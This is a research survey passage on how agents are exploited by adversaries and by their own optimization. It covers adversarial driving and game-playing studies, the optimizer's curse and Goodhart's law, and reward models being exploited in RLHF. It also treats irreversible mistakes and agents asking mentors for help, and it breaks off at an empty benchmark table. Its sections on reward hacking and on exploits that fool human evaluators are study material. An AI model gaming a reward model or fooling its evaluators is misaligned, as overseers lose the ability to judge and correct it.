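Driving studies mostly measure worst-case performance, with limits on what the adversary can do. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) tested two programs that follow another car on a simulated highway. The adversary drove the car in front and earned more reward as the gap between the cars shrank. The researchers limited the front car's speed and braking so that the follower could avoid any collision and would be at fault if one happened.

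Neither program had crashed in ten hours of ordinary simulated driving, and those tests suggested that the one trained to imitate an expert driver was safer. Against the adversaries, the imitator crashed 11,227 times in 50,000 episodes of up to five minutes each. The other program, which had learned by trial and error, crashed 16 times. The imitator's flaw was that it kept accelerating whenever the gap to the car in front was longer than two seconds, even if that car was braking hard.

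In *ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021), the same researchers later tried to repair the imitator. Before retraining, it crashed about 800 times in 2,500 episodes against new adversaries. They retrained it against 25 adversaries that were learning at the same time, and penalized it for departing from its original driving. Crashes fell to 78, and in ordinary traffic it still kept a gap of about two seconds and had no collisions.

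Two simpler methods worked badly. With a single adversary that did not learn, the program crashed in 2,490 of 2,500 episodes against new adversaries, and 55 times in ordinary driving. When the researchers also dropped the penalty, it never crashed, but it stayed an average of 21 seconds, or nearly 600 metres, behind the car in front, which would be impractical on a busy road. An agent that can keep its distance can defend itself reliably, but it may become much less useful.

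Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, also used an adversary that was only partly competitive, and found that it produced more meaningful disturbances and better overall driving. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains a driving agent against an adversary that distorts what the agent observes. According to the paper, distortions too small to cause an immediate failure can build up over a series of decisions until they cause an accident. An environment that forgives individual small errors may therefore still be dangerous if an adversary can combine them.

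### Ordinary results are a poor guide to the worst case

The table compares how several agents did in ordinary conditions and against the most effective opponent that researchers tried.

| Agent | Ordinary conditions | Most effective opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Slumbot (poker) | Second in the 2016 championship | Loses 4.02 big blinds per hand |
| DeepStack (poker) | Wins 0.49 big blinds per hand from professionals | No successful attack found |
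| OpenAI Five | Wins 99.4% of public games | Wins under 2% |
| Robot runner | Wins 53% | Wins 14% |
| Imitating driver | No crashes in ten hours | Crashes in about 32% of episodes |
| Trial-and-error driver | No crashes in ten hours | Crashes in 0.08% of episodes |

An agent's results in ordinary tests are a poor guide to how exploitable it is. Neither driving agent had crashed before an adversary tested it. In poker and driving, the more exploitable of two agents even did better in ordinary tests. DeepStack and AlphaStar's league show that an agent can also be both good in ordinary play and hard to exploit.

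It is harder to tell how much a forgiving environment helps, because the experiments differ in several ways. The poker attacker could look up its victim's probabilities, while the public had only four days against OpenAI Five and no access to its internals. Some adversaries trained for millions of steps. The agents also differ in skill, and their losses, counted in chips, lost games or crashes, have no common scale.

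A cleaner experiment would keep the agent fixed, give the attacker the same training budget each time, and change only how much the agent can lose from a mistake. In poker, researchers could attack the same program with stacks of 20 and 200 big blinds, or let it leave the table after losing a set amount. They would need to retrain the attacker for each condition, since the best way to exploit a program that can leave may be to win slowly enough that it stays.

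## Theory of what a mistake costs with and without an opponent

The imitating driver drove the same way as before, but it crashed thousands of times against adversaries because they put it in different situations. Decision theory offers ways to calculate how much worse such a change can make the consequences of a mistake.

### A blind spot that comes up once in 100,000 cases

Without an opponent, an agent's expected loss is the sum of P(s) × L(s) over all situations s, where P(s) is the chance that the situation arises and L(s) is how much worse the agent's action turns out there than the best one available. An opponent who can choose the situation will pick the one with the largest L(s), and the agent will lose that amount however rarely the situation would otherwise arise.

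Most opponents have only partial control. Suppose an agent that approves purchase orders has one blind spot, which costs the company $1,000 each time it comes up (these numbers are invented). By chance it comes up in one order out of 100,000, so the average loss is one cent per order. A fraudster who knows about it and can trigger it in 97% of attempts costs the company an average of $970 per attempt, or 97,000 times as much.

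If such fraudsters place a fraction q of all orders, the average loss per order is $0.01 × (1 − q) + $970 × q. They account for half of that loss when q is about one in 97,000, so the company can ignore them only if it has good reason to think they are much rarer than that. A check that removes the blind spot for ten cents per order would lose money without fraudsters, but it pays for itself once they place more than about one order in 10,800.

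Ordinary testing would probably miss the blind spot. A random sample of 10,000 orders has a 90% chance of containing no example of it, and the company would need to sample about 300,000 orders for a 95% chance of seeing one. KataGo's years of public play without a known exploit were weak evidence of safety for the same reason.

### Planning for chance and planning for an opponent

An agent that prepares for the wrong kind of environment also gets a lower payoff. *Some Criticisms of the General Models Used in Decision Making Experiments* (Wendt, 1973) gives an example with three actions and two possible events. The last column shows the average payoff if event 2 has an 80% chance.

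| Action | Event 1 | Event 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 20 | 14 |
| B | 2 | −1 | −0.4 |
| C | 100 | −50 | −20 |

If the events are random, A is the best choice. But if an opponent sees the agent's choice before picking the event, A yields −10 and C yields −50, so B is best because it never loses more than 1. The minimax rule is to choose the action with the least bad worst case. Wendt considers it suitable against a hostile opponent but too pessimistic when the events are random, since an agent using it assumes that the worst will happen whatever it does. In this example, an agent that follows the rule when there is no opponent gives up 14.4 per decision.

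An agent that can hide its choice has a better defence than choosing B. If it picks A with probability 5/6 and C with probability 1/6, it averages about 8.3 whichever event the opponent picks. When the events are random, this mixture still averages 5.7 less per decision than A, which would average 14. Like blinding the robot runner, this protection is worthwhile only if opponents are common enough or the losses they cause are large enough.

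### Small errors in matching pennies

A blind spot is a large error in a rare situation, but an agent can also be slightly wrong all the time. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Perfect play is to show heads exactly half the time.

Suppose the player who wants the coins to differ shows heads with probability 1/2 + e. The opponent's best response is to show heads every time, which wins with probability 1/2 + e and loses with probability 1/2 − e, for an average gain of 2e per round. With e = 0.05, the player loses 0.1 per round on average, or 100 over a thousand rounds.

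An opponent who shows heads and tails with equal probability gains nothing, however large e is. If the opponent shows heads with probability 1/2 + d, the player's average loss is 4ed. When d and e have opposite signs, this loss is negative, so the player gains from the error. Across many opponents whose habits are unrelated to the player's, these gains and losses cancel out, and the player loses on average only when the opponents' choices are correlated with the error.

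An opponent who doesn't know about a lean of e needs roughly 1/e² rounds to distinguish it from luck, which is 400 rounds for e = 0.05 and 40,000 for e = 0.005. Small errors are therefore hard to exploit in a short series against strangers. That protection disappears if the opponent can practise against a copy of the player, as the attackers of KataGo did, or look up the player's probabilities, as the poker attacker did.

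### Why small errors cost little near a smooth optimum

Many decisions without an opponent are even more forgiving. Suppose an agent chooses a number x, such as the amount of stock to order, and the result has value V(x), a smooth function that peaks at x*. The slope is zero at the peak, so a small error e loses about k × e², where k is half the curvature of V there. With k = 1 and e = 0.05, the loss is 0.0025.

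| Error e | Matching pennies, best response | Matching pennies, random opponent | Smooth optimum, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Halving the error halves the loss against a best-responding opponent but cuts the loss near a smooth optimum to a quarter, because the two payoff functions have differently shaped peaks. In matching pennies, a player's worst-case payoff is the lower of two straight lines, one for an opponent who always shows heads and one for an opponent who always shows tails. The lines meet at a corner, and every step away from it lowers the payoff by the same amount. A smooth function is almost flat at its peak, so the first steps away from it barely lower the payoff.

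k depends on the decision and on the units of x, so even near a smooth optimum, a small error can cause a large loss. With k = 40, an error of 0.05 would cause a loss of 0.1, the same as in matching pennies.

Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, calculated how little the average payoff in psychology experiments falls when a person's decision rule is slightly off the best one. In one of their examples, a person judges which of two objects is brighter and earns one cent for each correct answer. The person answers "the first" whenever their confidence in that answer exceeds a cutoff, and the best cutoff is 1/2. If all levels of confidence are equally common, the best cutoff earns an average of 0.75 cents per trial, and a cutoff that is off by e lowers that average by e² cents.

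The loss grows with the square of the error because a larger error changes more answers and also raises the average loss from each change. A cutoff of 0.55 instead of 0.50 changes the answer only when the person's confidence lies between those values, which happens in 5% of trials. In those trials the two answers are almost equally good, so choosing the worse one costs only 0.05 cents on average. The average loss over all trials is therefore 0.0025 cents, or a third of one percent of the person's earnings. If a correct answer won one cent and a wrong answer lost one, to match the stakes in matching pennies, the loss would be 0.005 cents, a twentieth of the 0.1 cents that an opponent playing a best response would win.

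Even large errors reduce earnings only slightly in this task. Winterfeldt and Edwards calculate that any cutoff between 1/4 and 3/4 loses at most about 8% of the best possible earnings, and that someone who picks a new cutoff at random for every trial loses no more than 12%. They suggest that payoffs that change little near the best choice help explain how the world functions despite so many poor decisions.

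They also warn that people have little incentive to correct mistakes that reduce their payoff only slightly, and that experimenters who rely on small payments can't be sure their subjects are trying to do well. The same should hold for an agent that learns from its results, so such mistakes may remain when someone finds a way to exploit them.

### Where the flat-peak argument fails

The argument covers small errors around a good decision, but KataGo's error about rings is large and doesn't involve a close call. The equivalent in the brightness task would be a person who judges cutoffs perfectly but is certain of the wrong answer whenever both objects are green. How much harm this error does depends on how often both objects are green, as in the purchase order example.

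Thresholds can also put the best choice right next to a large loss. If a train leaves at exactly nine, the best time to arrive is right at nine. Arriving a minute early means waiting a minute, while arriving a minute late may mean waiting an hour. If the departure time varies by several minutes, the average wait changes smoothly with arrival time, and the best plan leaves a margin. The line between winning and losing at Go is also a threshold of this kind.

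The argument also holds only if the options are continuous, or at least numerous and closely spaced, as Winterfeldt and Edwards emphasize. An agent that orders 105 boxes instead of 100 has made nearly the right decision. But there is no option between archiving a customer's records and deleting them, so choosing the wrong one can't be a small error.

Even a small average loss can lead to ruin. In a table Wendt reproduces, a gambler bets one unit at a time until reaching a target or going broke. Starting with 90 units and aiming for 100, the gambler goes broke 10% of the time if each bet is fair, but 87% of the time if the chance of winning each bet is 45%. A matching-pennies player with e = 0.05 has the same 45% chance of winning each round against a best response. Because of this risk of ruin, Wendt warns against maximizing only the expected payoff when a run of losses could put the decision-maker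 out of business. Percentages can also mislead when the stakes are high, because even 1% of a very large sum is a lot of money.

An error that does little harm to the person who makes it can do much more harm to others. In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen called behaviour "near-rational" if the person would gain only slightly by doing better. For example, a firm that is slow to change its prices loses little profit, but if many firms are slow at once, the effect on output and employment can be large. The firm's own loss grows with the square of its error, while the effect on everyone else grows in proportion to the error.

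This matters most when many people make the same error. Suppose a million agents each misjudge a price by 0.05. If their errors are independent, the average error is typically around 0.00005, but if they all err in the same direction, it is 0.05. *The Social Cost of Near-Rational Investment* (Hassan and Mertens, 2011) models a stock market in which households make small, correlated errors in their expectations. In the model, these errors make prices less informative, which can drastically reduce welfare even while the market appears efficient. This can happen without anyone looking for the households' errors. Many copies of one AI model could also make correlated errors, so an error that does little harm to each user could still be harmful overall.

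### An agent that searches can find its own errors

Even without an opponent, an agent's own choices can lead it into its blind spots more often than chance would. If it compares many options and takes the one it rates highest, it tends to pick ones it has overrated.

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to get less than it expects, even if its estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose an agent estimates the value of three options that are all truly worth 0, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, but the agent gets 0. With 30 such options, the highest estimate averages about 2.

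The effect shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. According to Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98% of the time. Because of a simulation error, the original article reported an expected disappointment of only 0.22 for the gap of one standard deviation.

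An agent can be disappointed by the result of a good decision, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If it picks among three worthless options, it loses nothing whichever it picks, even if it overestimated that option's value. It is worse off only if it acts on the inflated estimate, for example by paying 0.5 for something worth 0.

The decision itself gets worse when the agent knows some options better than others. Suppose it can take a familiar option that is certainly worth 1, or an unfamiliar one that is truly worth 0 but whose value it estimates with an error of standard deviation 1. It wrongly prefers the unfamiliar option 16% of the time. With three unfamiliar options, at least one looks better than the familiar one 40% of the time, and with 30, at least one does 99% of the time. Considering more options therefore makes this agent's choices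 worse, even without an opponent.

Smith and Winkler, and Gelman's earlier work, correct for the effect with Bayesian methods, which pull uncertain estimates towards what is typical for options of that kind. If the true values of unfamiliar options usually have a standard deviation of 0.5 around 0, the agent should multiply its estimate by 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²), or 0.2. An estimate of 2 then becomes 0.4, and the agent sensibly keeps the familiar option. But the correction depends on the agent knowing how unreliable its estimates are, so it would not help an agent that is confident and wrong, as KataGo is about its rings.

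### Search compared with a hostile opponent

A wide search can find a rare flaw almost as reliably as an opponent can. Suppose one option in 100,000 triggers an error that makes it look better than everything else. An agent that examines 100,000 randomly generated options has a 63% chance of finding at least one such option, and a 97% chance if it examines 350,000.

An opponent, however, looks for whatever hurts the agent most, while the agent's own search looks for whatever the agent rates most highly. The search therefore tends to select options the agent overrates and avoid those it underrates. The harm from an overrated option depends partly on luck, because the option may be nearly as good as the best one or it may be disastrous.

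*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer who can specify what they want only approximately, through an objective that scores outcomes. An agent that knows its environment then chooses the plan that scores highest. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent will produce a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

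Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. A coding agent that makes random changes to the software for a power grid would struggle to get even one change accepted, so doing serious damage would take skill. The paper also shows that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

This reverses the usual connection between skill and safety, but it depends heavily on the assumptions that the objective is fixed, the agent optimizes it completely, and almost all possible outcomes are far worse than the present. Marklund and colleagues note that most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed objective were benign, and that the designers could typically change the objective afterwards. They also distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that tries to do as badly as possible by the designer's standards,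 which could be much worse.

### How much optimization a flawed score can take

Optimizing a flawed score often helps at first and does harm later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible outputs, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst output scores highest because the score mixes quality with an irrelevant feature that this output has. The model produces it only 2% of the time and each of the others 49% of the time, so the score looks like a good guide in an ordinary sample.

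Now let the model produce several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. The results follow from the example's numbers:

| Outputs produced | Chance of keeping the worst one | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Choosing among four outputs improves the average because the score is usually right about the two common ones, but choosing among a hundred makes the average much worse than it would be with no selection.

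*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The effect of strong optimization depends on whether extreme scores come mainly from extreme quality or from extreme errors in the measure. If very good outputs are more common than very large errors, further optimization keeps helping. As large errors become relatively more common, further optimization first stops helping and then does harm. A designer deciding how far to optimize therefore needs to know about rare, extreme errors, but ordinary samples contain few of them.

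### The dispute over exploited reward models

Developers of language models use such scores in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict which output they prefer. The language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is in a similar position to KataGo against the attacker, because another system is learning to exploit its mistakes.

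After the Go results, Gleave and colleagues warned that a main model could exploit weaknesses in its reward model, and they called for training methods that tolerate this. A critic in the online discussion replied that ordinary training already does. When the main model finds an attack, people mark the resulting outputs as bad, and the reward model learns to score them lower. The extra feedback costs money, but the critic argued that developers have strong commercial reasons to use feedback efficiently. The critic also saw no reason why briefly learning to exploit a reward model should change how the main model behaves elsewhere.

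Adam Gleave replied that for this kind of training the problem is indeed mostly the amount of feedback required. At worst, the main model would move from one exploit to the next and never become useful, which would be wasteful but probably not dangerous. Gleave was still concerned about how fast the need for feedback grows. If it grows exponentially rather than proportionally as the goals get harder, calling it a matter of efficiency understates the problem. Some tasks may also need far more feedback than others, and developers under commercial pressure might settle for a less reliable score on those tasks.

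The critic and Gleave therefore agree on how the repair works when a person can judge the outputs, but disagree about how much it requires. They also disagree about whether it works at all when outputs are too complex for a person to judge. The critic expected a similar argument to hold for methods in which AI systems help people judge outputs, for example by debating each other. Gleave objected that the repair relies on a person who isn't fooled by the exploit, and that someone who can't assess an output can't correct it.

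### Evidence on the price of correction

According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), reward models become unreliable at high scores because they learned from the outputs of an earlier, weaker model. Repeatedly collecting human judgements of the new outputs and retraining seems to work, but it is expensive and slow. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that developers widely adopted this approach before anyone had systematically studied how well it prevents exploitation of the reward model.

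Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the need for data most directly, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its preference comparisons. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, had each small model choose the response it scored highest from samples of various sizes, and checked the choices against the large model's scores.

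The best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. In the idealized model that Aouad and colleagues use to explain the result, the improvement is at most σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}). Here σ is the standard deviation of response quality, p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and K measures how far training moves the main model from its starting point. Under this bound, raising the improvement from 4σ to 6σ takes at least about 22,000 times as many comparisons.

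The formula also implies that the K at which a developer stops optimizing should grow about as fast as log(pM). Stopping earlier misses possible improvements, and continuing much further risks optimizing the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true quality first rises with the square root of K and later declines. The new result ties the safe amount of optimization to the amount of data.

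The need for data does grow exponentially, but this is weak support for Gleave because the bound applies however the developer uses the comparisons. Even a reward model without any exploitable quirks would face it. Much of the data is needed because exceptionally good responses are hard to identify, and better robustness would not change that. The experiment also fixed the comparisons in advance, while the critic's argument relies on collecting new ones after each exploit appears. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work, along with tests that use human judges and actual training of the main model. The experiment therefore shows that optimizing too hard against a fixed reward model is harmful, but it does not measure how much data it would take to repair one during training.

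*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that repairs can never be complete. It applies a result from the economics of employment contracts, that workers with several duties shift their effort towards the ones their employer measures. Any evaluation covers a limited number of qualities, so a system that optimizes for it will neglect the others. This is a good reason to expect some distortion after every repair, but the distortion need not be large, and an employer can often tolerate staff who neglect a few minor duties.

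The critic's case is therefore strongest for work that people can check easily, such as a short summary or a program with a clear purpose. It is weaker for a long proof or a large design that no single person can assess, because people may not notice that the main model has found an exploit. Gleave saw a possible solution in an evaluator that abstains when an output is too complex or looks like an attack. Such an evaluator would need to detect the outputs it can't judge, rather than judge every output correctly. Gleave thought this might be much easier than full robustness, though still hard.

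## Theory of irreversible mistakes and asking for help

An agent that acts in the world also has to recognize what it can't judge, and it may be unable to undo actions such as deleting a file or sending a payment. Learning theorists have found some conditions under which such an agent can still do well. These conditions mostly concern whether the agent can recover from a mistake and whether it can ask for help before making one.

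### Regret and the way back from a mistake

Theorists usually describe an environment as a set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, partly by chance. A policy assigns an action to each state, and an agent's regret is how much less reward it collects than the best policy would. For example, if the best policy earns 1 point per minute and a learning agent earns 9,400 points in 10,000 minutes, its regret is 600. Learners make mistakes early on, so the usual aim is for average regret per step to shrink towards zero.

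Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a classic guarantee for a learner that initially knows only the number of states and actions. The learner considers all the environments that fit its experience so far and acts as if it were in the most rewarding one. If it is wrong, it learns something from the mistake. Over T steps, with S states and A actions per state, its regret is at most about D × S × √(A × T), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. D is the environment's diameter, the largest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the fastest policy. Because of the square root, the average regret per step falls towards zero as T grows.

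The diameter D of the environment is the average number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another by the fastest route, for the pair of states where this takes longest. A poor action may take the agent into a "bad part" of the environment, and getting back may take about D steps, as Auer, Jaksch and Ortner explain in the conference version of the paper.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 point per minute and turns into an aisle that takes 30 minutes to leave. It loses up to 30 points, or 0.3% of what it could earn in 10,000 minutes. If the aisle takes 3,000 minutes to leave, it loses up to 30%. Under the guarantee, doubling D quadruples the time a learner may need to bring its average regret down to a given level. No learning method can remove the dependence on D entirely, because Auer and colleagues construct environments in which every learner's regret is at least about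 √(D × S × A × T).

*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) refines the diameter by measuring the reward lost in getting from one state to another instead of the time taken. This better reflects how forgiving an environment is, since a robot that can do useful work on the way back loses little even if the trip is long.

If the aisle ends in a pit, D is infinite and the guarantee is worthless. Theorists usually rule out pits by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other, or that someone regularly resets it to a starting state. KataGo's training had such resets, because each game started afresh regardless of how the last one went. A deployed agent may have no reset, or only an expensive one. Dai therefore treats a reset as an action the agent can choose, and measures how safely the agent learns by counting its resets.

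### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a simple example to show why learners need some assumption of this kind. An agent has two actions. One leads to Heaven, where it earns a high reward forever, and the other to Hell, where it earns a low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which until it has tried one, and then it can't go back.

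Suppose an agent gets 1 point per step in Heaven and none in Hell, and 1,000 steps remain after the choice. If the agent picks the left action with probability p, its expected regret is 1,000 × (1 − p) when left leads to Heaven and 1,000 × p when right does. At least one of these is 500 or more, so no learner can guarantee an expected regret below 500. A safe third option worth half a point per step would not help, since an agent that always takes it may also miss 500 points.

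Real actions rarely come without clues. An agent that has read a lot about computers knows that erasing a disk is dangerous without having to try it. What the example does establish is that the agent must get such knowledge from somewhere other than its own trials, unless it can recover from them. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make guarantees possible into three groups:

| Assumption | Common forms | Where it fails |
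|---|---|---|
| The agent can recover from every error | Resets; every state reachable from every other | Car crashes, leaked data |
| The agent has prior knowledge | It knows which actions are catastrophic, or knows one safe policy and gets resets | New situations that the knowledge doesn't cover |
| The agent can get help | A mentor answers its questions | No mentor is available, or the agent doesn't ask |

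The definition of regret can also affect whether irreversible mistakes count. Some theorists compare the agent only with what the best policy would earn from the agent's current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell incurs no regret there, because every action is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor from the same state and let each follow its own path, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has very large regret.

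### How an agent can learn from a mentor

In their model, the mentor shows what they would do whenever the agent asks. The agent never observes its rewards, so it learns only from these answers. A catastrophe is an error that the agent can't repair. For each decision, the agent goes through the following steps:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do. To do this, it keeps a large set of candidate rules for the mentor's behaviour, and gives more weight to the rules that have predicted past answers well.
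2. It looks up the earlier situations in which it asked and the mentor took the predicted action, and finds the one most similar to the present situation.
3. If even that one differs by more than a threshold ε, the agent asks, copies the mentor's action and remembers the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.
5. It also asks at random moments, including in familiar situations, and reduces the weight of every candidate rule that got the answer wrong.

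The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the threshold limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The threshold works only if similar situations call for similar actions, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. The assumption is that, for any two situations s and s′ and some fixed number L,

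|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

Suppose an agent operates a crane and the mentor has lifted a 500 kg load. If L is 0.0001 per kilogram, then treating a 510 kg load the way the mentor treated the 500 kg one adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an accident. With a threshold of 20 kg, the agent can lift the 510 kg load without asking. It would ask for help with a 600 kg load unless it had seen the mentor lift a load within 20 kg of that weight.

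### The number of questions

Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both shrink towards zero as the number of steps, T, grows. Both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

The crane example has one dimension, the weight of the load. Over 100 million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the agent would ask for help about 1% of the time and make about 100 mistakes. Each mistake would add at most 0.0001 × L to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 0.01 × L. The total risk falls as the number of steps, T, grows because the agent uses a smaller threshold for longer runs. It asks more questions in total, but on a smaller share of its steps.

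When situations are complicated, the agent has to ask an impractical number of questions to cover the range of situations it could face. With ten dimensions, it would need about 10⁴⁴ steps before the share of steps on which it asked for help fell to 1%. In a run of a million steps, it would ask more than half the time. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest giving the agent a set of examples to start from. A language-model agent has learned from a huge number of examples before its first task, so it may need far less help, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

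The guarantee also depends on the mentor's skill. An agent that learns from a cautious but mediocre crane operator will become cautious and mediocre. Plaut and colleagues note that Kosoy proved a stronger result in 2019, in which the agent eventually performs nearly as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result assumes finitely many states and possible environments.

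### Small risks add up

Similarity between situations isn't enough by itself. In the earlier paper *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that without further assumptions, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

The proof places situations along a line divided into many short sections. In each section one of two actions is completely safe, but knowing which one doesn't help the agent predict the safe action in the next section. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the wrong action causes catastrophe 1 time in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks about 1,000 sections and guesses in the other 9,000 gets about 4,500 of them wrong. Each wrong action carries little risk, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them over a million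 steps, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result therefore requires the mentor to follow a rule that the agent can learn from a limited number of examples. How simple the rule must be depends on how the situations are chosen. Suppose the mentor lifts every load below a certain cutoff and refuses the rest. If loads arrive at random, the agent soon learns the cutoff quite precisely. But an opponent can keep the agent guessing indefinitely by always choosing a load between the heaviest one that the agent knows is acceptable and the lightest one that it knows is too heavy.

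When an opponent chooses the situations, Plaut and colleagues prove their general guarantee only for rules where a learner can make at most a fixed number of wrong guesses. They also show that asking for help can work for some other rules, and leave the general case open. Such an opponent therefore makes the problem harder, but not always impossible.

### An agent with nobody to ask

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. The agent has a policy that works well in one familiar situation, and the reward for acting changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations. The agent learns nothing by abstaining, so it has to take some risks to learn.

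Liaw and Plaut prove that if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret. They also prove that if every situation is very unfamiliar, even a cautious agent has no safe place to learn, and the best it can do is abstain every time.

Between these extremes, the algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T. It always abstains outside this region and divides the inside into small cells. It acts in each cell until the results show that acting there does harm, then abstains in that cell for good. When T is a million steps, the radius is about 14. With L = 1, the worst loss from a single action inside the region is therefore also about 14, which is tiny compared with what the agent could gain over a million steps, so the agent can learn there by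 trial and error.

If situations arrive at random from a fixed distribution, the average regret per step again goes to zero, though slowly when there are many dimensions. Part of the regret comes from opportunities outside the trusted region. If 5% of an agent's tasks lie outside it and each would have earned the full 1 point, the agent gives up 5,000 points over 100,000 tasks. The guarantee doesn't cover an opponent who picks the situations. Such an opponent could presumably make the agent useless by sending it only unfamiliar ones, but it could not trick the agent into a large loss as long as the agent measured unfamiliarity correctly.

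### Blind spots in the measure of familiarity

All of these algorithms rely on the agent to recognize unfamiliar situations, which depends on how it represents them. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays that measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm. The risk of cancer is probably similar, so an agent can apply what it learned from one to the other. But if the risk rose sharply at 3 mm, a representation based on size alone would make two very different cases look almost the same, and the agent would need one that places them far apart.

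The theorem requires the agent only to measure how far a situation is from those it has asked about, not to understand the situation. But it must measure this distance perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem. A blind spot may be a case where the agent's description of a situation leaves out the feature that matters, so the situation looks familiar and the agent has no reason to ask.

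Trinh and Plaut (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found something close to this in CoinRun, a simple video game. Agents that always find the coin at the end of a level during training tend to learn to run to the end instead of to the coin, and they fail when the coin is somewhere else. Trinh and Plaut let such agents ask a supervisor for help and compared several rules for when to ask. Asking consistently improved results, but under the rules that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all, so the agent would not have detected that the coin was in an unusual place.

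In CoinRun a late question was still useful. It would be useless if the mistake were irreversible.

An agent may also have to decide when to ask an expert for help without having practised with one. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this harder problem, in which the agent encounters both the expert and the changed environment only after training.

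### What this would mean for Go

KataGo could not ask for help in any of the Go experiments, so applying these results to Go is an inference. Its estimate of its winning chances falls too late to prompt a useful request for help. If KataGo asked whenever that estimate was below 99.9%, it would ask constantly in ordinary games.

A detector that measured familiarity might do better. Large vulnerable rings hardly ever occurred in KataGo's training games, so comparing the shapes on the board with those games could reveal a ring well before the capture. But nearly every position after the opening is new in some respect, and the detector would have to pick out the differences that matter. Go also fits the similarity assumption badly, because two boards that differ by one stone can have opposite winners. A move that a mentor played on one board may be disastrous on the other. An attacker could also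 train against the detector, to find rings that it classifies as familiar.

Finding a mentor would be the easy part, because the moves that save a ring can be simple. A mentor far weaker than KataGo overall could still save the game.

### Whether current agents ask at the right time

Language-model agents can ask questions in plain words, and many products have a built-in way to do so. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested how well four leading models of early 2026 ask for help. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database-query tasks. For example, a task might call for "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who gave the missing fact if the question was about it and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

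The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the facts and then when it had to ask for them.

| Model | Database, all facts | Database, must ask | Programming, all facts | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
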